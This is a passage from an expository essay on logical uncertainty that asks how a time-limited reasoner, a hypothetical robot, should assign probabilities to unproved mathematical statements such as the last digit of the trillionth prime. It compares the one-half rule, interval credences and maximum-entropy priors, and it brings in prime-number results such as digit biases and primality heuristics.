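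A completely ignorant robot has the interval [0, 1] for every open statement. A, "A and B" and "A and not B" can all have this interval at once, because they need not have the same probability within any one assignment. The robot also never accepts a sure loss. It pays nothing for any single ticket on the last digit, but it would pay $1 for all ten together, because the ten probabilities add up to 1 in every assignment in the set. Norton's I can't represent this connection between the tickets.

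Of course, a robot that never pays for a single ticket also never wins anything on one. Evidence might be expected to narrow the interval, but [0, 1] may never narrow. Suppose the robot finds a clue that is 100 times as likely if A is true as if A is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on A by 100:

- An initial interval from 0.1 to 0.9 has odds from 1/9 to 9. The new odds run from about 11 to 900, and the interval shrinks to roughly 0.917 to 0.999.
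- An initial interval from 0 to 1 contains probabilities as small as you like. A probability of 1/101 becomes 1/2, and one of 1/10,001 becomes about 0.01. However strong the clue, some starting point ends up near 0 and another near 1, so the interval is still [0, 1].

A proof of A would narrow the interval, since it rules out "not A". But nothing short of a proof or refutation changes the beliefs of a robot that starts from [0, 1], so it has the same problem as a robot that follows the one-half rule. Starting from a narrower interval fixes this, but then someone has to justify the endpoints, and "I know nothing" no longer justifies them.

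### Measuring the damage

If some incoherence is unavoidable, it would help to know how severe it is. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed measures that divide the guaranteed loss by the amount at risk. The division is needed because doubling every bet doubles the loss without making the credences any worse. One version calculates the amount at risk by adding up the most that the person quoting the prices could lose on each ticket taken separately, and another does the same for the person betting against them.

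The first version gives these figures for the one-half rule, with a person who puts 55% on each side of a coin for comparison:

| Prices | Sure loss | Amount at risk | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on heads and on tails | $0.10 | $1.10 | 0.09 |
| 1/2 on A, "A and B" and "A and not B" | $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 on each of four possible last digits | $1 | $2 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 on each of ten possible last digits | $4 | $5 | 0.80 |

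With n alternatives, the robot loses a fraction 1 − 2/n of its money. If the tickets were on the last two digits, which have 100 possibilities, it would lose 98%. The one-half rule is therefore very far from coherent on long lists of alternatives, and it gets worse as the question becomes more detailed.

A measure of this kind lets us compare incoherent reasoners, which a yes-or-no test of coherence can't do. But the comparison depends on what the bookmaker knows. Suppose she has somehow computed the last digit. A robot with the sensible credence of 1/10 in each digit sells her the winning ticket for 10 cents and loses 90 cents. A robot that follows the one-half rule sells her the same ticket for 50 cents and loses 50 cents. Each robot loses everything it risked on the ticket, so both have a rate of 1. If we divide by the bookmaker's risk instead, the rates are 9 for the first robot and 1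 for the second. Against a bookmaker who knows all of arithmetic, then, a credence of 1/10 looks either no better than 1/2 or much worse, depending on whose risk we divide by.

The degree of incoherence gives sensible results only if we count just the losses that a bookmaker with the robot's own limits could guarantee. The robot that gives each digit probability 1/10 then has a rate of 0, and the robot that gives each digit 1/2 has a rate of 0.8. So the measure needs a limit on deduction like Gaifman's before anyone can apply it to mathematical statements.

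A rate of 0 also doesn't determine which coherent prices to choose. The robot could repair its credences in A, "A and B" and "A and not B" by leaving A at 1/2 and lowering the other two to 1/4. It could instead leave A and "A and B" at 1/2 and lower "A and not B" to 0, which would make it certain that if the first digit is even, the second is too. Or it could raise A to 1 and leave the other two at 1/2, which would make it certain that the first digit is even, though nobody has computed it. All three repairs have a rate of 0, but only the first avoids claiming knowledge that the robot doesn't have.

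## What does maximum entropy assign, and how does each new theorem change it?

The maximum-entropy prior makes the repair that leaves A at 1/2 and lowers the two compounds to 1/4. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* applies this prior to a robot that keeps proving theorems while the clock runs. In its plainest form the procedure has four steps:

1. List the basic statements and write down every truth assignment to them, one to a row.
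2. Prove theorems until time runs out.
3. Strike out every row that contradicts a theorem.
4. Give the remaining rows equal weight. The credence in a statement is then the share of the remaining rows in which it is true.

Manfred takes from Jaynes a distinction between rules that keep credences consistent with each other, such as the product rule, and rules that assign credences in the first place, such as giving equal credences when the information is equivalent. Step 4 is a rule of the second kind. Until deduction reaches a statement, the robot may use only what earlier theorems establish about it. Even "1 + 1 = 2" gets probability 1/2 from a robot that hasn't yet proved it, because the robot treats it as only a string of symbols.

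Striking out the rows where a new theorem is false and sharing their weight among the rest is what Bayes' theorem prescribes, since the theorem has probability 1 in the rows where it is true and 0 in the others. The order of the theorems can greatly affect the robot's intermediate beliefs but not its final ones, because the same rows remain at the end.

### Three statements, step by step

Manfred works through an example with three statements, exactly one of which is true. To make it concrete, let A, B and C be the statements that the number of primes below 10^100 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 and 2, respectively, when divided by 3. The robot starts with all eight rows of the truth table and discovers the logical connections between the statements one at a time.

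| New theorem | Rows left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last theorem doesn't mention A, yet it raises P(A) from 1/4 to 1/3. Before it, the four remaining rows were "only A", "only B", "only C" and "B and C". The theorem rules out "B and C", which leaves A true in one row of three. If the robot had proved this theorem first, it would have ruled out two of the eight rows, one with A true and one with A false, and P(A) would have stayed at 1/2. Manfred concludes that the robot can't wait for a theorem that names A before updating P(A). It also has to keep track of every statement that earlier theorems have tied to A, directly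 or through other statements.

Manfred also gives the reader an exercise, which is to determine whether a further theorem can lower the probability of the right answer. It can. If the remainder is 0, so that A is true, two correct theorems lower P(A) from 4/7 to 1/4 and raise the logarithmic loss on A from 0.81 bits to 2 bits.

The robot's probabilities still improve as a whole. The true row, "only A", rises from 1/8 to 1/7, 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3, because correct theorems remove only false rows, and each removal leaves the true row a larger share. This is guaranteed only for the complete row, but most bets are on single statements.

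Nor could the robot have seen the fall coming. With seven rows left, five agree with "A and B are not both true", so the robot gives that statement 5/7. If it turned out true, P(A) would be 2/5. If it turned out false, A would be certain. The average is

5/7 × 2/5 + 2/7 × 1 = 4/7,

which is the credence it already has.

A robot that runs out of time at the row of the table with four assignments left gives A probability 1/4 and B probability 1/2, so it would choose a free ticket on B over one on A. These probabilities are coherent given what the robot has proved, but they differ only because it stopped after checking A against the other two remainders and before checking B against C. Nothing about prime numbers favours B, and if the robot had started with B, B would have probability 1/4 instead.

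### The trillionth prime again

For the last digit of the trillionth prime, the ten basic statements run from "it ends in 0" to "it ends in 9", so there are 2^10 = 1,024 rows.

| What the robot has proved so far | Rows left | P(ends in 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 512/1,024 = 1/2 |
| At least one of the ten statements is true | 1,023 | 512/1,023 ≈ 0.5005 |
| Also, no two of them are true | 10 | 1/10 |
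| Also, the digit isn't 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | 4 | 1/4 |

Manfred likes the starting point because assigning 1/2 to every statement takes no time, so a robot with a few milliseconds can already make a guess. But with 1/2 on every digit, the robot has no favourite, and a random pick wins the cookie one time in ten. Proving that exactly one statement is true cuts every credence from about 1/2 to 1/10. The bookmaker can then no longer exploit the robot with her ten tickets, but its chance of winning the cookie stays the same. That chance improves only when the robot uses what it knows about primes to exclude six digits.

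The answer also doesn't depend on the one half in the first row of the table. If the robot had started each digit at 0.9, or at 0.01, independently of the others, the ten digits would still have probability 1/10 each conditional on exactly one being true. After the six exclusions, the remaining four would still have 1/4 each. The answer depends only on the theorems and on the prior treating the digits alike.

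Stopping halfway can also do more damage here than in the three-statement case. Suppose the last digit is 3, and the robot has proved that at least one digit is right. It then proves in nine short steps that 3 excludes each of the others. If time runs out at this point, there is one row in which the number ends in 3 and 2^9 − 1 = 511 rows in which it doesn't, because the robot hasn't yet proved that, say, 7 and 9 exclude each other. So the correct digit has a credence of 1/512, and each of the nine wrong ones has 1/2. Any sensible robot would avoid this by proving "exactly one" in a single step from the fact that a number has only one last digit. It won't always have such a step for statements whose connections are harder to find.

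### Why equal weights at all?

Under some mild additional assumptions, maximum entropy is the only rule for choosing probabilities that meets a list of conditions any such rule ought to meet. This is a stronger argument for it than "don't make things up". One condition is that information about one subject shouldn't change the probabilities for an unrelated subject. Another is that learning something your chosen probabilities already satisfied shouldn't change them. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, reviews these results, which are due to Shore and Johnson and to Paris and Vencovská.

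Paris explicitly states that the uniqueness result requires the constraints to contain everything the reasoner knows. Jaeger gives an example where they don't. Someone tells you that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy picks 0.6, the value nearest to one half. But whoever gave you that range probably tossed the coin many times and put a margin on either side of the frequency they saw, so 0.75 is a better guess. How the range reached you is also information, but maximum entropy doesn't take it into account.

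The robot can read its statements, so it knows more about them than its theorems record, but the procedure makes it ignore this extra knowledge. The procedure also makes it ignore how it found those theorems, for instance that it tested 3 before the other digits.

### The answer depends on the list

Let A now be "the 10^100th digit of π is even". If A is the only basic statement, there are two rows and P(A) is 1/2. If we add a second basic statement, "the digit is 4", there are four rows. It is a theorem that the second statement implies A, which rules out the row where the digit is 4 but not even. A is true in two of the remaining three rows, so P(A) is now 2/3, though the robot has learned nothing about π.

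In general, add m statements that each imply A, and suppose the robot proves those m implications and nothing else. If A is true, the added statements can be true or false in any combination, which makes 2^m rows. If A is false they must all be false, which makes one row. Therefore

P(A) = 2^m / (2^m + 1).

This is 2/3 for m = 1 and 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, for m = 10.

The trouble remains even when the robot has proved every connection among the statements on its list, as in the next table.

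| Basic statements | Rows left | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/2 |
| A and "the digit is 4" | 3 | 2/3 |
| A and one statement for each even digit | 6 | 5/6 |
| A and one statement for each odd digit | 6 | 1/6 |
| A and one statement for each of the ten digits | 10 | 1/2 |

When the list contains the even digits, A is true in five rows, and a single row, "none of these", covers all the odd digits. The last list is the right one, but the procedure gives no reason to prefer it.

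The same thing happens with non-mathematical statements. Jaeger gets a probability of 1/2 for life on Mars if "life" is a basic statement, but 3/4 if the basic statements are "plant life" and "animal life" and "life" means either. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller get 1/2 for "the object is colourful", but 7/8 if "colourful" is defined as "red or blue or green". They also give an example that matches the digit 4 case. If half of all birds fly, maximum entropy gives "this is a bird" a probability of 1/2 when the basic statements are "bird" and "flies", and 2/3 when they are "bird" and "flying bird".

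Under maximum entropy, adding an unrelated statement to the list doesn't change the probabilities of the others. It only splits every row into two, one where the new statement is true and one where it is false. Only statements that the robot has connected to A can change P(A). Jaeger points out that not every rule has this property. A rule that averages over all the probability distributions the evidence allows can change its answer about heads because the word "quarter" was added to the vocabulary.

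### Could a better rule ignore the list?

Halpern and Koller proved that any rule that gives the same answers however the problem is described does essentially nothing beyond logical deduction when the evidence consists of certainties. The robot's evidence is all theorems, so such a rule would leave it with 0, 1, or no opinion at all about each statement. The robot couldn't even treat two statements as independent by default when it knows nothing about either. Any rule that gives the robot an opinion before there is a proof must therefore depend to some extent on the list, whether or not the rule uses maximum entropy.

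Some go further and defend the dependence on language. Paris first proposed that probabilities should stay the same when "A₁ or A₂" replaces A, and showed that no rule that always gives a single answer can meet this requirement. Jaeger reports that Paris and Vencovská later argued that the requirement was unreasonable, because whether someone writes A or "A₁ or A₂" is relevant information. Halpern and Koller agree that a choice of language carries a lot of information. As a compromise, they suggest that answers should have to stay the same under sensible translations, such as "colourful" into "red or blue or green", but not under translations such as "red" into "sparrow".

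That is plausible for everyday words, which people keep because the distinctions are useful, but much less so for a list that a robot builds while looking for a proof. A mathematician who hopes to prove A collects statements that would imply it. By the formula above, ten such statements, all unproved, take P(A) to 0.999. A mathematician who hopes to refute A collects its consequences and looks for a false one. Ten untested consequences take P(A) to 1/1,025, by the same counting with true and false exchanged. Neither mathematician knows anything about whether A is true, yet the prior makes each of them nearly certain of what they set out to show.

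### No limit as the list grows

Extending the list toward every sentence may not make the probabilities settle down. In the LessWrong thread *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, participants discussed the results of a meeting on logic and probability held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. One of them considered picking a random truth assignment for a finite set S of sentences. The objection was that this has "a nasty dependence on S" and that the probabilities don't converge as S grows.

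The formula for sufficient conditions is enough to see why. Let the list contain j statements that imply A and k statements that A implies, and let the robot know only these implications. If A is true, its k consequences are true and the other j statements are free, which makes 2^j rows. If A is false, the j statements are false and the k consequences are free, which makes 2^k rows. So

P(A) = 2^j / (2^j + 2^k).

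P(A) depends only on the difference between j and k. With ten sufficient conditions and no consequences, P(A) is 1,024/1,025. Adding twenty consequences lowers it to 1/1,025, and adding twenty more sufficient conditions raises it back to 1,024/1,025. This can continue indefinitely, because for any X, "A and X" implies A, and A implies "A or X".

A defender can answer that the robot ought to take the structure of "A and X" into account. If X is also on the list, and the robot has proved that "A and X" is true exactly when both its parts are, then the compound adds no new row to the truth table and P(A) doesn't change. But interesting sufficient conditions in mathematics can seldom be broken down this way. They imply A through a long argument, and no truth table over the other statements on the list reproduces them.

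Manfred's ideal agent lists every statement from the start, which removes the choice of a list but doesn't solve the problem. Statements that appear in no theorem don't affect P(A), so P(A) now depends on which implications the robot has found, and it swings in the same way as the search goes on. One participant in the MIRI thread accepted that no method can end up giving probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, but still thought a reasoner shouldn't have to alternate between belief and disbelief forever.

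### Maximum entropy relative to what?

Behind the list stands a more general fact about entropy. The formula −Σ p log p treats all rows as equals. The general version gives each row a weight w in advance, and the set of weights goes by the name of a base measure:

H = −Σ p log₂(p / w).

With w = 1 for every row, this is the ordinary formula. If nothing else constrains the probabilities, H is highest when each p is proportional to w. If theorems rule out some rows, the probabilities of the remaining rows keep the same proportions.

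The list with A and the five even digits gave P(A) = 5/6. Five of its six rows correspond to one digit each, and the sixth covers all five odd digits. If we give the sixth row a weight of 5, the total weight is 10 and P(A) is 5/10. This is correct, but only because we built the answer into the weights.

When the evidence consists of theorems, maximising entropy only removes the excluded rows from the original weighting, so the choice of weights already determines the probabilities. That choice includes a judgement about which rows to count and the decision to count each once, but the name "maximum entropy" suggests that the mathematics alone determines the least opinionated answer.

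If the total weight is infinite, there may be no maximum-entropy distribution. As davidad points out in *davidad's shortform*, spreading the probability more widely then always gives a higher entropy. Suppose a robot knows that a run of a hundred sevens occurs somewhere in the digits of π, and wants to know where the first one begins. Equal probabilities for the first N positions have an entropy of log₂ N bits. Doubling N adds one bit, so the entropy can grow without limit.

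### The cost of counting

The robot was supposed to use this prior because it has no time to compute. That works for a handful of statements. A machine that checks a billion rows a second can check about 10^10 rows in ten seconds, enough for 33 basic statements. But 100 statements need about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, which would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. Manfred admits that writing out the rows is "a pain" for long lists and recommends it only when there are about as many statements as there are possible last digits.

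Some lists have shortcuts, such as the ten digits, where symmetry gives the count at once, but we can't expect one for every list. The general task is to count the truth assignments that satisfy a given set of conditions. This problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer could check quickly one by one. Nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in the worst case. Even deciding whether a compound statement has a probability above 0 requires deciding whether any row makes it true, which is the standard example of a hard search problem. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. If every theorem has the form "these two are not both true", the row with everything false always survives, but counting all the surviving rows is still #P-complete.

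Storing only one probability per statement doesn't avoid this problem. In the three-statement example, the robot at one stage had P(A) = 1/4 and P(B) = P(C) = 1/2. To update P(A) after learning that B and C are not both true, it also needs the probabilities of "B and C" (1/4) and "A, B and C" (0). A participant in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* who liked the idea of storing only the probabilities of statements came to the same conclusion. The robot also needs the correlations between statements, and the easiest way to store them is in a truth table.

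Sampling is another way to avoid the full count. The robot tosses a coin for each statement, discards the results if they contradict a theorem, and tries again. This gives the right probabilities, but for the ten possible last digits only 10 of the 1,024 outcomes are consistent with the theorems, so a usable sample takes about 102 attempts on average. For the hundred possibilities for the last two digits, it would take about 10^28 attempts.

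Settling one statement at a time and letting the theorem fix the rest avoids wasted tosses but can give the wrong probabilities, as a small example in the MIRI thread shows. Suppose it is a theorem that exactly one of A, B and C is true. The robot tosses a coin for A. If A comes up true, B and C must be false. Otherwise the robot tosses for B, and C follows. This gives A probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, when all three should have 1/3. The mistake is to toss for A with its old credence of 1/2 instead of its credence given the theorem, which the robot has to count rows to find.

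So far, the robot has ignored the internal structure of its basic statements. Taking account of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" inside them makes matters worse. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) spreads belief over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities for statements with quantifiers, and the memory this needs grows faster than exponentially with how deeply the quantifiers are nested. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents an algorithm by Paul Christiano that is meant to run in reasonable time by relaxing the demand for logical consistency. Christiano describes the main technical difficulty as relaxing it without losing the ability to draw useful inferences or to update correctly on evidence.

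## What does one half miss about the digits of primes?

Anyone who reads "the trillionth prime ends in 7" can tell that it concerns the last digit of a large prime. Theorems about the digits of large primes support very different credences for different questions. The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so we can compare each credence with the truth.

### The last digit

A prime above 5 can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. By the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions, for any number q, the primes tend to split equally among the forms qn + a in which a and q have no common factor (Granville and Martin, *Prime Number Races*). With q = 10, these forms are 10n + 1, 10n + 3, 10n + 7 and 10n + 9, so in the limit each last digit gets a quarter of the primes.

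The shares become nearly equal early, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Of the primes up to a million, 19,617 end in 1, 19,665 in 3, 19,621 in 7 and 19,593 in 9. *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016) gives counts for the first hundred million primes, and each of the four totals is within 563 of 25 million.

The robot can use the share of all primes ending in each digit as its credence about this one, because it knows only that its prime is large and roughly where it lies, and neither fact favours any of the four possible last digits. Each digit therefore gets 1/4. The maximum-entropy prior also assigns 1/4 to each, but it would still assign 1/4 to 3 if half of all primes ended in 3.

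The next table gives total scores for the ten statements "it ends in 0" to "it ends in 9". The totals would be the same if the true digit were 1, 7 or 9 instead of 3.

| Credences | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for all ten digits | 2.5 | 10 bits |
| 1/2 for 1, 3, 7 and 9, and 0 for the rest | 1 | 4 bits |
| 1/10 for all ten digits | 0.90 | 4.69 bits |
| 1/4 for 1, 3, 7 and 9, and 0 for the rest | 0.75 | 3.25 bits |

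For example, the robot that assigns probability 1/4 to each of four digits has a squared error of (3/4)² on the true digit and (1/4)² on each of the three false ones, for a total of 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

Most of the improvement over the top row comes from knowing that a number, prime or not, has only one last digit, which lowers the log loss from 10 bits to 4.69. Knowing which digits a prime can end in lowers it by another 1.44 bits. The second row is what the one-half rule gives after the robot has refuted six of the statements. Its squared error is higher than that of a robot that knows there is only one last digit but knows nothing about primes.

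We can also test the probability 1/4 on other primes of the same kind. OEIS's *Final digit of the (10^n)-th prime* gives the last digits of the 10th prime, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on up to the 10^24th. Of these 24 primes, three end in 1, eight in 3, four in 7 and nine in 9. If the four digits were equally likely, we would expect about six of each, and a random draw of 24 is often at least this uneven.

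### The first digits

The first digits of the trillionth prime are much easier to find than the last one, because a formula gives the approximate size of the nth prime:

n × (ln n + ln ln n − 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 10^12, ln n is about 27.631 and ln ln n is about 3.319, so the estimate is 29.950 trillion. Further terms make it more accurate, as the next table shows. The true value is 29.996224 trillion.

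| Terms in the bracket | Estimate (trillions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ln n | 27.631 | −2.4 trillion |
| ln n + ln ln n − 1 | 29.950 | −46 billion |
| The same, plus (ln ln n − 2) / ln n | 29.99769 | +1.5 billion |
| The same, minus ((ln ln n)² − 6 ln ln n + 11) / (2 (ln n)²) | 29.99632 | +94 million |

A pocket calculator can do all of this in far less than the robot's ten seconds, if someone has given it the formula.

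*New estimates for the nth prime number* (Axler, 2017) turns the estimate into proven upper and lower bounds by slightly changing the 11 in the last term. For n = 10^12, the bounds put the prime between 29.99598 and 29.99654 trillion, so its first four digits must be 2999. Once the robot has worked this out, even the one-half rule gives "it starts with 2999" a credence of 1.

The one-half rule goes wrong at the fifth digit. Axler's bounds leave only 5 and 6, and the rule gives each 1/2. These credences are coherent, since there are only two alternatives, but they're poor because only about 3% of the interval between the bounds lies below 29.996 trillion, where the fifth digit would be 5. If the robot spreads its credence evenly over the interval, 6 gets about 0.97. The digit is 6, so the even spread has a log loss of about 0.04 bits, compared with 1 bit for the one-half rule.

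For the sixth digit, the same even spread gives about 0.18 to each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the little that remains to 5 and 9. The robot can do better with the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to x, which adds up their expected density. Granville and Martin's figures show that this estimate is too high by 108,970 at 10^13 and by 314,889 at 10^14. Primes of this size are about 31 apart on average, so Gauss's count should reach a trillion between 3 million and 10 million below the trillionth prime. That is close enough to make the robot nearly sure that the sixth digit is 2, though these figures don't prove it.

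Axler's bounds are too far apart to narrow down the digits further to the right. The tenth digit goes through all ten values more than 5,000 times between them, so each value gets probability 1/10.

People could make such estimates before anyone had proved the formula. *The n-th prime asymptotically* (Arias de Reyna and Toulisse, 2012) describes a formula that Ivan Pervushin published in 1894, which he had found by experiment using only a list of primes up to 3 million. His formula starts with the same terms, ln n + ln ln n − 1, and gives about 29.965 trillion for the trillionth prime, which is 0.1% too low. In the same year, the mathematician Ernesto Cesàro derived the terms in the table, but he had to assume that a formula of this kind existed. Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin's work later supplied the missing proof. In 1894 nobody could have proved that the trillionth prime starts with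 2, but anyone who gave that statement a credence of 1/2 would have ignored very good evidence.

The contrast between first and last digits grows with larger primes. The 10^100th prime has 103 digits, and nobody knows them all. Arias de Reyna and Toulisse give an error bound that holds if the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes, is true. With that bound, a fairly short calculation would determine about the first 46 digits. Each of the four possible last digits would still get probability 1/4.

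### The digit sum

A number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so the digit sum of a prime above 3 is never a multiple of 3. The statement that the digit sum of the trillionth prime is a multiple of 3 should therefore get credence 0 (the sum is 71). The theorem about arithmetic progressions, now with q = 3, gives 1/2 to each of the other two remainders. A robot that knew only that there are three possible remainders would give 1/3 to each.

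By contrast, 1/2 is the right credence for "the digit sum of the trillionth prime is even", even though the statement is false, because in the limit half of all primes have an even digit sum. In 1968 the mathematician Alexander Gelfond asked how the digit sums of primes are distributed, and in 2010 Mauduit and Rivat proved in *Sur un problème de Gelfond* that they spread evenly over arithmetic progressions, apart from some well-known exceptions such as the multiples of 3.

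Even and odd digit sums are already about equally common among small primes. Of the 25 primes below 100, 13 have an even digit sum and 12 an odd one. Of the 18 primes that OEIS's *a(n) = (10^n)-th prime* gives for n = 1 to 18, nine have an even digit sum and nine an odd one.

Gelfond's question took 42 years to answer, but 1/2 was already the sensible credence in 1968, because nobody had a reason to favour even digit sums over odd ones. A robot following the one-half rule would have scored the same as Mauduit and Rivat on this question.

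The one-half rule does much worse on "the digit sum is above 100". The first five digits, 29996, add up to 35. If the remaining digits behave like random ones, the eight in the middle average 4.5 each and the last averages 5, so the expected total is about 76, with a standard deviation of about 9. The probability of a total above 100 is therefore less than 1%, but the rule assigns it 1/2.

A commenter on Manfred's post about the robot and the cookie suggested using digit sums to improve the guess about the last digit. This would work for someone who knew the other thirteen digits. They add up to 68, so a final 1 or 7 would make the number divisible by 3, leaving only 3 and 9. The robot doesn't know those digits, though, and knowing the whole prime's remainder on division by 3 wouldn't help. If that remainder is 2, for example, a large prime leaves a remainder of 11, 17, 23 or 29 on division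 by 30. The primes divide equally among these four remainders and end in 1, 7, 3 and 9 respectively, so each digit still has probability 1/4.

### If the robot knows the previous prime's last digit

In 2016 Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan described a pattern in the last digits of neighbouring primes. If each prime's last digit were independent of the previous one's, all sixteen pairs would be about equally common, and a prime ending in 1 would be followed by another ending in 1 about 25% of the time. Among the first hundred million primes, about 25 million end in 1, but the next prime also ends in 1 in only 4,623,042 of those cases, or 18.5%. The next table gives all their counts as percentages.

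| Previous prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| 7 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 17.8% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 32.0% | 25.5% | 24.1% | 18.5% |

Part of the reason is that some gaps between primes are more common than others. A final digit repeats only if the gap is a multiple of 10. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) reports, in a later addition about this bias, that the most common gap among primes up to 2^34 is 6, which leads from a final 1 to a final 7. After a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 also come before the next number ending in 1. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan argue that this can't fully explain the bias, because gaps shorter than 10 become too rare among large primes to cause a bias of the size they predict.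 Their own explanation is also unproven, because it relies on a conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood about how often given patterns of primes occur.

They conjecture that the bias disappears in the limit, but very slowly. For primes up to x, the leading terms of their formula put the share of repeats at about

1/4 × (1 − (1.5 ln ln x + 0.34) / ln x).

For x = 10^12, the formula gives 20.2%, and their count gives 19.7% for primes ending in 1. By the formula, the share doesn't reach 24% until x has about 90 digits.

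The bias doesn't affect the credences of a robot that doesn't know the previous prime's last digit, because each column of the table averages 25% over the four rows. If the robot learns that the previous prime ends in 1, it should go by the counts up to 10^12 and give 3 and 7 about 0.29 each, 9 about 0.23 and 1 about 0.20. Its chance of a cookie rises from 25% to about 29%, but its expected log loss for the digit falls only from 2 bits to 1.98. Someone who knows the whole previous prime has no use for the bias, because they can find the next prime by testing the next few dozen numbers.

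### Chebyshev's bias

In an 1853 letter, Pafnuty Chebyshev noted a much smaller irregularity: more primes have the form 4n + 3 than 4n + 1. The last digits 3 and 7 are also usually slightly more common among primes than 1 and 9. *Highly biased prime number races* (2012) attributes the bias between two such groups of primes to whether their remainders are quadratic residues, meaning remainders that a square number can leave. The square of an odd number that isn't a multiple of 5 ends in 1 or 9, the two digits that tend to be less common.

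The usual leader falls behind in some races. Granville and Martin report that 10,386 primes up to 500,000 end in 1 and 10,382 end in 3. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the usual loser takes the lead infinitely often in the races between 4n + 1 and 4n + 3 and between 3n + 1 and 3n + 2.

The robot can ignore Chebyshev's bias when it bets. Of the first hundred million primes, 25,000,401 end in 7, so accounting for the bias would raise its credence that a prime ends in 7 from 0.25 to about 0.250004.

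### Are primes a flattering example?

Another commenter under Manfred's post objected that primes make the use of probability in mathematics look better than it is. Primes spread so evenly over the possible last digits that treating the digit as random gives good answers, and theorems guarantee this. Other areas of mathematics offer no such guarantee.

Manfred replied that the last digit of the trillionth prime is 3, with no distribution over other digits, and that 1/4 only expresses the robot's ignorance. The commenter answered that for a robot that can't compute the prime, the question is effectively about "some high prime", and the theorem applies to that. So they agreed on 1/4 but disagreed about how well the method behind it would apply to other questions.

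One of the commenter's examples was the last digit of the number of different groups with n elements. (A group is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules like those of addition.) There is one group for n = 13 and 14 groups for n = 16. The commenter doubted that these last digits settle into stable proportions as n grows.

The other example concerns smooth structures, which are, roughly, the different ways of doing calculus on n-dimensional space. There is exactly one for every n except 4, where there are uncountably many. Suppose the robot proves there is exactly one in every other dimension, then runs out of time. If it extrapolates from the pattern and gives probability 0.99 to "there is exactly one in dimension 4", its squared error is 0.98 and its log loss is 6.64 bits. With a probability of one half, they would be 0.25 and 1 bit. Manfred replied that his robot wouldn't extrapolate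 like this, because it uses only theorems that connect the other dimensions to dimension 4.

Answering 1/2 gives a smaller error for dimension 4, but the commenter picked that dimension because it's the exception. If we asked the same question about every dimension from 1 to 100, a robot that always answered 0.99 would have a total squared error of 0.99, compared with 25 for a robot that always answered 1/2.

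The objection is a good one against expecting an even spread of credence over the possible answers to work everywhere. An even spread fails even for some digits of primes, since spreading credence over the nine possible first digits gives 2 only 1/9. But the objection does little to support the one-half rule. If n is prime, there is exactly one group with n elements, so "the last digit of the number of groups is 1" deserves credence 1. If the robot knows nothing useful about n, assigning 1/10 to each last digit gives a total squared error of 0.90 and a log loss of 4.69 bits, while assigning 1/2 to each gives 2.5 and 10 bits. These totals are the same whichever digit is right, so 1/10 does better here even if the last digits follow no stable proportions.

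## How can known structure give a credence without a proof?

Suppose someone wants to know whether 67,867,967 is prime. The one-half rule gives 1/2 until they have the answer. But by the prime number theorem, about 1/ln n of the numbers close to a large n are prime. Here ln n is 18.03, so the credence starts at about 5.5%, assuming the reasoner has noticed nothing that distinguishes this number from its neighbours.

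The last digit rules out 2 and 5 as divisors, and the digits add up to 56, which rules out 3. Every prime of this size passes these tests, but a share 1/p of all numbers fails the test for the prime p. By Bayes' theorem, passing that test multiplies the credence by p/(p − 1), so after 2, 3 and 5 it is

5.5% × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 21%.

No other prime below 100 divides the number either.

| Primes tried | Credence that 67,867,967 is prime |
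|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 2 and 3 | 17% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 21% |
| All six up to 13 | 29% |
| All 25 below 100 | 46% |

Multiplying the factors assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. This is true for small primes. Of every six consecutive numbers, exactly two are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and 2/6 is 1/2 × 2/3. For large primes it's only approximately true. For instance, a number of this size can't have three prime factors above 1,000, but if the tests were independent, some numbers would.

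These errors add up. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, use a classical result of Mertens, which gives a credence of about 1.78 × ln B / ln n that a number n is prime if it has no prime factor up to B. For n = 67,867,967 and B = 8,238, which is about the square root of n, the formula gives 89%. But a number with no prime factor up to its square root is certainly prime, so the credence should be 1.

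Raising 2 to the power n − 1 and dividing by n is a faster test than the thousand or so remaining divisions. If n is an odd prime, the remainder is 1, and for 67,867,967 it is 1. Below 100 million, about 5.76 million primes pass this test and only 2,057 composite numbers do, so someone who knew only this result could have 99.96% credence that the number is prime, which it is.

### How can a coherent robot be unsure?

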